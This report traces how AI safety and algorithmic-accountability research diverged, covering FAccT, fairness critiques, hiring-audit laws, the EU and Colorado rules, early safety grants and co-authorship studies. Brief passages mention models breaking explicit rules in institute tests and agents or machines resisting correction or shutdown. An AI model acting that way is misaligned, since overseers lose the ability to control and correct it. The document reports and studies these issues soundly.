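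Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned". The Independent noted that the old remit had covered wider effects on society as well as crime and security. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the new name "disappointing" and accused the government of downgrading its standards. The department replied, in effect, that the institute should focus on "the most serious risks".

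Kyle's best argument is that elected politicians and courts, more than a technical institute, should decide what counts as discrimination. The dispute over COMPAS showed that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, so someone has to choose between them. But the institute could have measured how models treat different groups and left that choice to others. It already had staff who test the most advanced models, and a policy department may find their expertise hard to replace. Amodei had defended a similar division of labour in 2016, provided enough people worked on the other part.

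The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focus on "demonstrable risks" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Discrimination would also have met that standard, because researchers had already demonstrated racial bias in software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

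## What algorithmic accountability kept and dropped after 2017

While safety researchers took up misuse and loss of control, accountability researchers mostly kept working on the subjects of their early documents: explanation, audit, redress and fairness. Governments turned parts of all four into rules. Accountability researchers also took up corporate power and language models, and some criticized how their field had first defined fairness.

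### From workshop to conference

The FAT/ML workshops led to the FAT* conference, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. Its call for papers listed topics under fairness, accountability and transparency, many of them technical, such as formal definitions of bias and ways to turn legal ideas of fairness into mathematical objectives. Authors registered each paper under one or more of six subject areas, only one of which covered law, policy and social science.

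The call restored privacy and the ethics of experiments on users, two subjects that the FAT/ML group had dropped from its principles. It did not mention labour, competition between companies or catastrophic failure, though the organisers said their list was not complete.

The scope widened quickly. The 2019 *CFP* for FAT*, by then an ACM conference, announced a separate track for law, policy and humanistic or critical work. The organisers later changed the name to FAccT. The programme chairs said in FAccT (2025) that they had broadened the topics again to keep the conference a "big tent".

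Audits and other evaluations are now the largest area of work at FAccT. Of the conference's 325 papers in 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluation, 78 about people's experiences of computer systems, 40 about power and practice, and only 32 about developing or deploying systems (FAccT, 2026). Most people at the conference no longer work on how to build a fair classifier, the question the organisers of the 2014 workshop asked first.

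### Five traps in fairness research

The best-known criticism of the field's technical agenda came from within the field. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described five "traps" and argued that researchers had treated fairness as a property of software, when it is a property of the courts, employers and other institutions that use the software. Two of the paper's five co-authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the FAT/ML principles.

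The *framing trap* is to leave people or institutions that affect the outcome out of the analysis. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups. Judges detain all 20 from group A but overrule the score for 10 of the 20 from group B. The score has the same false positive rate for both groups, but the court wrongly jails twice as many people from group A. Selbst and colleagues point out that judges do not follow risk scores consistently, so a guarantee about the scores is weak evidence of who goes to jail.

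Programmers like code that they can reuse, which leads to the *portability trap*. Some researchers had designed a "fair wrapper" to go around any classifier, whether it predicted crime or loan defaults. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share and pay for electricity. They think methods for handling distributional shift help only a little, because these methods treat a new setting as a change in the statistics. Importance weighting can correct for a court whose defendants are younger than those in the training data, but it doesn't account for the fact that a false positive in court may mean months in jail, while in hiring it means one unnecessary interview.

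The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social idea. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. Researchers turned this rule into a mathematical definition of disparate impact. In law, however, a rate below 80% does not settle the case. The employer can reply that its test was job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicants can then try to show that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

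New software can also change the institution that adopts it, which Selbst and colleagues call the *ripple effect trap*. Judges punish people for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score measures only how likely someone is to reoffend. A judge who sees a score at every sentencing may gradually give more weight to locking up dangerous people because the score quantifies only the risk they pose.

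The last is the *solutionism trap*, the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. Courts use software to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, but Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a hearing is often just a sign of being poor. If defendants stay away because they can't get time off work, evening hearings might help more than better predictions.

The paper supports its arguments with examples but does not measure how often fairness software fails for any of the five reasons. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They advise researchers to include at least one social element, such as an institution or a regulation, in whatever they define as the system. For the risk score, that could mean testing how judges use it as well as what it predicts.

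In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) made the related complaint that discussions of AI bias were going over problems that people who study inequality had long understood and had more specific terms for.

### Was work on bias a diversion?

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum had gone further in their December 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that bias is a social problem, which computer scientists cannot solve by adjusting software, and that apparent success could do harm. For example, fixing a face-recognition system that works poorly on women of colour makes it less unfair, but also makes it a better tool for watching them.

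They worried more that the effort to remove bias kept people from asking whether companies should build a system at all, and who should decide. According to a summary by the translation company cApStAn, they wanted accountability mechanisms outside the companies, and the option to stop any automated system that does great harm to society.

In 2016 Crawford called superintelligence a distraction from biased software. Two years later, Powles and Nissenbaum called biased software a distraction too. Both claims are equally hard to test because nobody knows what the researchers would otherwise have worked on.

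A good reply to both criticisms is that measuring bias has practical uses. Obermeyer's team could convince a manufacturer that its healthcare program was biased because they had measured the bias. The error rates ProPublica published raised more doubt about the use of risk scores in court than general objections had. Legislators who want to ban or restrict unfair software need a test that officials can apply.

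New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, shows that a measurable definition is useful to legislators but doesn't settle how to carry out an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules direct auditors to use historical data from the tool's use, but leave them to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

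### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support a decision about someone. The assessment is a questionnaire that rates the system from level I (little impact) to level IV (very high impact).

The impact assessment in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making resembles the FAT/ML group's Social Impact Statement, except that the answers determine which requirements a system must meet. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and experts must review any system above level I. Departments must also test their data for bias, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to appeal. The directive includes all four of the accountability field's main demands in some form, but it covers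 only the government's own software and not, for example, a private employer's hiring tool.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers private employers. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants in the city that they use the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City was the first place in the world to require such audits for commercial software.

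The audit reports *impact ratios*, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The hiring tool in the earlier Social Impact Statement example chose 216 of 600 men (36%) and 84 of 400 women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 36, or 0.58, well below four-fifths. An employer in New York would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, which sets no minimum ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

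Individual applicants gain little they can use. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, and nobody has to explain a rejection.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it leaves each employer to judge whether its software is covered. Software is covered, for example, if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

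Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to withhold them. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found that missing data about applicants could often hide a ratio below four-fifths. Suppose a tool selects 200 of the 500 applicants who say they are men (40%) and 140 of the 400 who say they are women (35%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.88. Another 100 applicants do not give their sex, and the tool rejects them all. If they are all women, the true rate for women is 140 of 500, or 28%, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

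The city has not enforced the law well either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

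The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote about the gaps in its enforcement. The New York City Council (2026) has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

This record supports both sides of the argument over measurement. Without a formula, there would have been no audits to collect and nothing for the Comptroller to check. But an employer can satisfy the formula while its software treats women unfairly, as Selbst and colleagues had warned. Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

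### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Developers must look for bias in their data and correct it, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. People affected by a decision have a right to an explanation in many cases, and can complain to a regulator. But most developers assess their own compliance, so outside audits like those New York requires are the exception.

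These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU passed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for most stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, the leasing industry federation, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products.

The amendment also eased the conflict between privacy and fairness that the FAT/ML principles had left unresolved. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the new text widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

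### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most direct American attempt to make fairness a legal duty. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

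Explanation and redress are most of what remains. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or medical care. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what the software did. They can then correct mistakes in their data and ask for a human review.

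Under the bill, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits without knowing why an application had scored highly would not have met these requirements. But companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse an employer with thousands of rejected applicants.

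The bill also excludes advertising, search and product recommendations, so a job site that shows well-paid vacancies to more men than women might not be covered. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it and, until 2030, must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

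The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, though according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them.

| Rule | Explanation | Audit | Redress | Fairness | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | Impact assessment; expert review above level I | Departments must say how to appeal | Tests for bias | In force for federal departments |
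| Local Law 144 | Only a notice that the employer uses a tool | Yearly, independent and public | None of its own | Impact ratios, with no minimum | In force, poorly enforced |
| EU high-risk rules | In many cases | Mostly by the developer itself | Complaint to a regulator | Developers must look for bias and correct it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Within 30 days of a bad result | None | Correction of data; human review where reasonable | No duty of its own | Due to begin on 1 January 2027 |

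New York makes employers measure discrimination but not explain a rejection. Colorado has chosen to require explanations instead, so an applicant in Denver may soon learn why software marked her down but will have no way to see whether it marks down other women too.

### Labour and corporate power

Labour was one of AI Now's themes from the start, and its later reports tied labour increasingly closely to the power of large technology companies.

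In the *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues asked companies to give up trade secrecy claims that hindered accountability, and to protect whistleblowers and employees who organise. Whittaker had just helped lead a walkout at Google, where she still worked. The 2019 report called for a ban on using software that claims to read people's emotions in any important decision about their lives, a demand that a company could not satisfy by publishing error rates.

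By 2023 AI Now had become openly doubtful about audits. In *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West described the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies as the main problem, and warned that audits could entrench those companies by taking the place of stronger rules. Local Law 144 gives this some support, since employers could comply by publishing a table, but it does not show that New York would have passed a stronger law without the option of audits.

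Crawford had earlier complained that talk of superintelligence was a distraction. *Artificial Power*, a June 2025 AI Now report by Kate Brennan, Kak and West, argued that talk of artificial general intelligence also helps companies, because a technology that is supposed to solve everything can justify almost any amount of funding and freedom from regulation. That may explain why executives make such predictions, but it is not evidence that they are false.

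The FAccT conference has moved in the same direction. Its current call, for 2027, lists labour and economic effects, antitrust, the environment, and "resistance, refusal, and contestation" among its topics.

### Language models and "Stochastic Parrots"

Language models entered the field largely through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented at FAccT in March 2021. The early accountability documents had been about software that produces a score or a decision, but Bender and colleagues wrote about programs that produce text and asked whether these programs had become too big.

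Part of their answer was a familiar point about training data. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Cleaning the data could introduce further bias. One common filter removed every page containing any word from a list of obscene terms, including pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. Bender and colleagues argued that nobody can find such problems in a dataset too large to document, and that developers should not collect more data than they can document.

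"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" added problems that no audit of a classifier would find, such as the energy that training uses and the expense that keeps smaller groups out. It also warned that people would read meaning into fluent text from a program that only stitches words together, which it called a "parrot". That description of language models is disputed, but the points about data, energy and cost do not depend on it.

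Before the paper was published, Google, where Gebru helped lead a team on AI ethics, asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She objected, and in December 2020 she lost her job. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. The FAT/ML group had relied on companies to examine their own products, but Google had tried to stop its staff from publishing a critical review of a technology the company was building.

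Language models have since become a common subject at the conference. One of the 2025 papers there from Stanford's AI laboratory (SAIL) studied chatbots as therapists and found that they stigmatised people and responded inappropriately.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

The field now names safety as a topic. FAccT's call for 2027 includes "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", value alignment, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. None of these was in the 2018 list. Chan and colleagues' paper on increasingly agentic systems had already appeared at the conference in 2023.

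But the call also rules out work that lacks "deep engagement with the social components" of computer systems or deals with "purely hypothetical concerns". The 2026 FAccT call uses the same wording. A mathematical paper on whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off would probably fail both tests, while a study of whether hospital staff notice when an AI agent breaks its instructions would probably be welcome.

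The rule makes sense for a conference that wants to influence how people use technology now. It is hard to apply, though, because some worries that were hypothetical in 2018 no longer are. Leading models have broken explicit rules in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example. The rule also suits catastrophic misuse poorly, since anyone who hopes to prevent a disaster has to study it before it happens. Bender and colleagues did discuss misuse, but their example was extremists using a language model to fill message boards with propaganda and attract recruits.

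The rules in Canada, New York and Colorado do not cover loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The EU's AI Act does, in a part separate from its rules on hiring and credit. That part puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons and "unintended issues of control". European legislators put both fields' concerns into one law, but mostly as different duties for different companies.

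## Did the documents set each field's scope or record it?

AI safety and algorithmic accountability were still largely separate in 2026, but their founding documents did not necessarily cause this. Most of the authors were already working on the subjects they recommended, which suggests that the documents mainly recorded existing interests. But the open letter also helped to attract money for safety research, and safety researchers still use the five problems in *Concrete Problems* to define their field.

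### Where the first safety grants went

On 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter became public, CSER (2015) announced Elon Musk's gift of $10 million for a grants programme that the Future of Life Institute would run. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, worth $6.5 million in total according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises every project. The grants divide roughly as follows, though several would fit in more than one row.

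| Main subject | Grants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security of AI software | 9 | Percy Liang: systems that notice when their assumptions fail |
| Teaching machines human values or ethics | 6 | Stuart Russell: learning what people want by watching them |
| Control of very capable or self-improving systems | 6 | Benja Fallenstein: agents that accept correction |
| Forecasts and strategy for advanced AI | 5 | Nick Bostrom: a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge |
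| Work and markets | 4 | Michael Webb: taxes in an automated economy |
| Law, weapons and professional ethics | 4 | Heather Roff: human control of autonomous weapons |
| Training students and researchers | 2 | Jacob Steinhardt: a summer programme for gifted teenagers |
| Explaining a machine's decisions | 1 | Manuela Veloso: robots that answer questions about their choices |
| Fairness or discrimination | 0 | None |

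Three of the grants touch on accountability. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous agent, such as a shopping assistant or a self-driving car, causes harm. Veloso wanted people to be able to question and correct a robot, and Michael Wooldridge's team at Oxford began work on a code of ethics for AI research. None of the three was about software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Benjamin Rubinstein's project mentions credit, but only as one of several areas where people might manipulate data to fool a model.

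The Future of Life Institute limited its call for proposals to research that "aims to help maximize the societal benefit of AI", which could easily include research on fair lending. But the institute's long guide for applicants never mentioned discriminatory decisions. The list of winners doesn't show whether reviewers rejected fairness projects or nobody proposed any.

A subject left out of the first round in 2015 could also be left out of later ones. The institute expected future competitions to focus on the areas that proved most successful, and planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million that way, so a subject with no projects in the first round would have no results to support further funding.

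### How much did the letter change?

Kumar (2015) writes in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the agreement among the letter's signatories moved Musk to fund the programme. Musk gave the same reason: "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". But he had attended the conference in Puerto Rico and was already afraid of dangerous AI, so he might have paid for such research without the letter.

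The letter also had some effect on the US government. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that a programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell then argued for including language like the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is fairly direct evidence that the letter gave its authors access to a much larger source of money. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific information.

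The grants probably changed less than their number suggests. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy judged that nine promising projects would probably not have happened without the programme. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and these recipients would have been "somewhat likely" to pursue similar projects anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway.

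These are rough judgements by a funder about its own programme, and the institute's staff read them before publication. But a funder has more reason to exaggerate its influence than to play it down, so its doubts are quite credible.

The list of winners supports those doubts. At least 12 of the 37 lead researchers had written the priorities paper, commented on it or published work that it cites. Tom Dietterich and Roff had commented on the draft, for example, and Daniel Weld had co-written a paper on safe agents in 1994. The programme helped such people do more research on a subject they already knew.

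Fallenstein had co-written MIRI's 2014 agenda, which Russell and colleagues cite in the priorities paper. Fallenstein's proposal then cited the priorities paper to explain why the research mattered, and promised to "continue our preliminary efforts" on two of the paper's problems. The priorities paper may have helped MIRI win the funding, but MIRI had already chosen the problems.

### From the grants to *Concrete Problems*

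Paul Christiano's grant, which supported his share of *Concrete Problems*, was $50,000, less than 1% of the programme's total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. He proposed to study systems that behave as a human supervisor would have if one had been involved. Part of the difficulty was how people could supervise a machine in areas too complex for them to reason about unaided, which is close to what *Concrete Problems* calls scalable oversight.

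Other grants from 2015 covered more problems on the same list. Weld wanted to prevent planning programs from causing harmful side effects. Brian Ziebart worked on prediction under covariate shift, and Liang on systems that fail silently in new conditions. Amodei and colleagues were therefore partly collecting problems that others had already begun to study. They also credit informal posts by two of them as an inspiration.

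Dario Amodei may well have known of these projects, because he sat on the panel that reviewed the applications. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy, which he advised, believed but was not certain that the ten would not have advanced without him. It did not name the proposals.

The open letter led to funding, some of which supported the next agenda paper. But the paper probably did not depend on that funding, because Google employed three of its six authors, and Christiano, another author, did some of his work under other arrangements.

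Researchers were also organising around these problems before the paper came out. Two days after its release, Steinhardt and others held a workshop in New York on reliable machine learning, which the grants programme helped to fund. Participants discussed how to keep classifiers working under attack and how to train agents to avoid risk. One reported that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions".

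### People who worked on several documents

The accountability documents had no comparable grants programme, so their influence is harder to trace. Solon Barocas co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop in 2014, then worked on the FAT/ML principles and both AI Now reports. He could have brought the same ideas to each document, so similarities between them are weak evidence that one influenced another. The FAT/ML community clearly predated its list of principles, since the workshop's organisers had asked about fairness and outside testing almost two years before the principles called for them.

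Ryan Calo came closest to working in both fields. He commented on a draft of the priorities paper, and he and Kate Crawford later criticized the focus on future AI. At least one person who cared about automated decisions therefore saw the safety agenda early, though his comments are unknown.

The two fields had other points of contact in 2017, mostly on weapons. The second AI Now report drew on Roff and Asaro, who both had grants from the Future of Life Institute. It also cited, in a footnote, a paper on malevolent AI that the institute lists among the publications from its grants. The report thus used some research from the safety programme, but not its technical work on learning systems.

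One of the 2015 grants gave Wendell Wallach $180,000 for three workshops to connect separate groups, because researchers on machine ethics and safety were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields". His examples included driverless cars, service robots, drones, computer networks that collect data, and autonomous weapons, but not lending or hiring software.

### How separate are the two fields?

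*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and the main machine learning conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard those that were not about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

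They then looked at who had written papers with whom, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both. The three percentages fit together if, out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 cross between the fields:

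> Safety: 469 ÷ (469 + 169) = 73.5%
>
> Ethics: 362 ÷ (362 + 169) = 68.2%
>
> Overall: (469 + 362) ÷ 1,000 = 83.1%

Each collaboration across the fields counts against both groups' figures but only once in the overall figure, so the overall figure makes the separation look somewhat larger than the other two do. The separation is still real, because only about half of all the collaborations counted would fall within one field if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

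The 83.1% figure may also leave out many people who work across both fields. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in this network had papers that matched keywords from both lists. The arithmetic doesn't seem to allow for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller probably either excluded these authors or assigned them to one side. If these authors were excluded, the figure describes only specialists.

Another of their tests gives a milder result. They counted how many pairs of authors one can connect in five steps, each from an author to a co-author.

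| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One from each field | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the middle figure is below the 21.5% they would expect from randomly assigned labels. But an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers are loosely connected to one another, perhaps because they come from many disciplines.

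They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowers that figure to 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from a few people having a great many co-authors rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

These numbers cannot show that the founding documents caused the separation. The data start in 2020, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. People also tend to write papers with others who study the same thing, and Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with another pair of subjects, such as robotics and translation. Co-authorship measures who works together, but people can read and use the work of researchers they have never written with.

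Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from recent surveys that consider the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. This is good evidence that the 2016 list still affects how researchers define AI safety. But if the list helped decide which papers counted as safety research, the results can't be an independent test of whether it set the field's boundary.

### A wider definition of safety

A review that used a different method found a less distinctive field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 candidates, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including the priorities paper and *Concrete Problems*, and then narrowed the set to 383 by reading.

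The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research mostly continues ordinary engineering work on reliability, and that people are wrong to equate it with catastrophic risk.

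That conclusion depends partly on the search. A method for training a classifier on mislabelled photographs counts as safety research if its authors call it "robust" and say they want AI to be safe, even if they did not know of *Concrete Problems*. The search terms do not include "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", so the review is a poor guide to how much safety research deals with those subjects. It also covers mainly peer-reviewed work, although *Concrete Problems* was a preprint and much discussion of advanced AI takes place on online forums.

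The number of papers per year has grown since 2016, when *Concrete Problems* appeared. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute the growth partly to the spread of deep learning, which would have given researchers more systems to worry about even without a new agenda. Separating that effect from the paper's influence would require tracing which projects began because researchers had read it. Citation counts would not be enough, since researchers often cite a well-known agenda to introduce work they had already planned.

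### Why the Asilomar principles did not join the fields

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017 show that one document could include concerns from both fields. One of the 23 principles would require any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, which is close to what the FAT/ML group had asked for two months earlier. Two others concern privacy, and the last concerns superintelligence. None mentions discrimination, the subject that most clearly divided the fields.

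The Asilomar Principles did not lead to a joint research programme, and there is no direct evidence of why. One likely reason is that they were mainly a statement of values. Someone could agree that courts need explanations and that superintelligence should benefit everyone without learning what experiment to run next. *Concrete Problems* had suggested experiments, and funding had followed the 2015 letter within days.

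The Asilomar principles were also poorly timed, because the institute had already committed $6.5 million to projects that could run for up to three years, most of them starting by September 2015. The AI Now report treated the principles as another voluntary code that nobody would enforce, so AI Now had little reason to build research on them.

Roytburg and Miller suggest, but do not test, that two deeper disagreements keep researchers apart. One is the complaint in Crawford's articles that work on distant catastrophes is a distraction. The other is that many engineers find demands for justice too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller also blame separate conferences, university departments and sources of funding, which a shared list of principles does not change.
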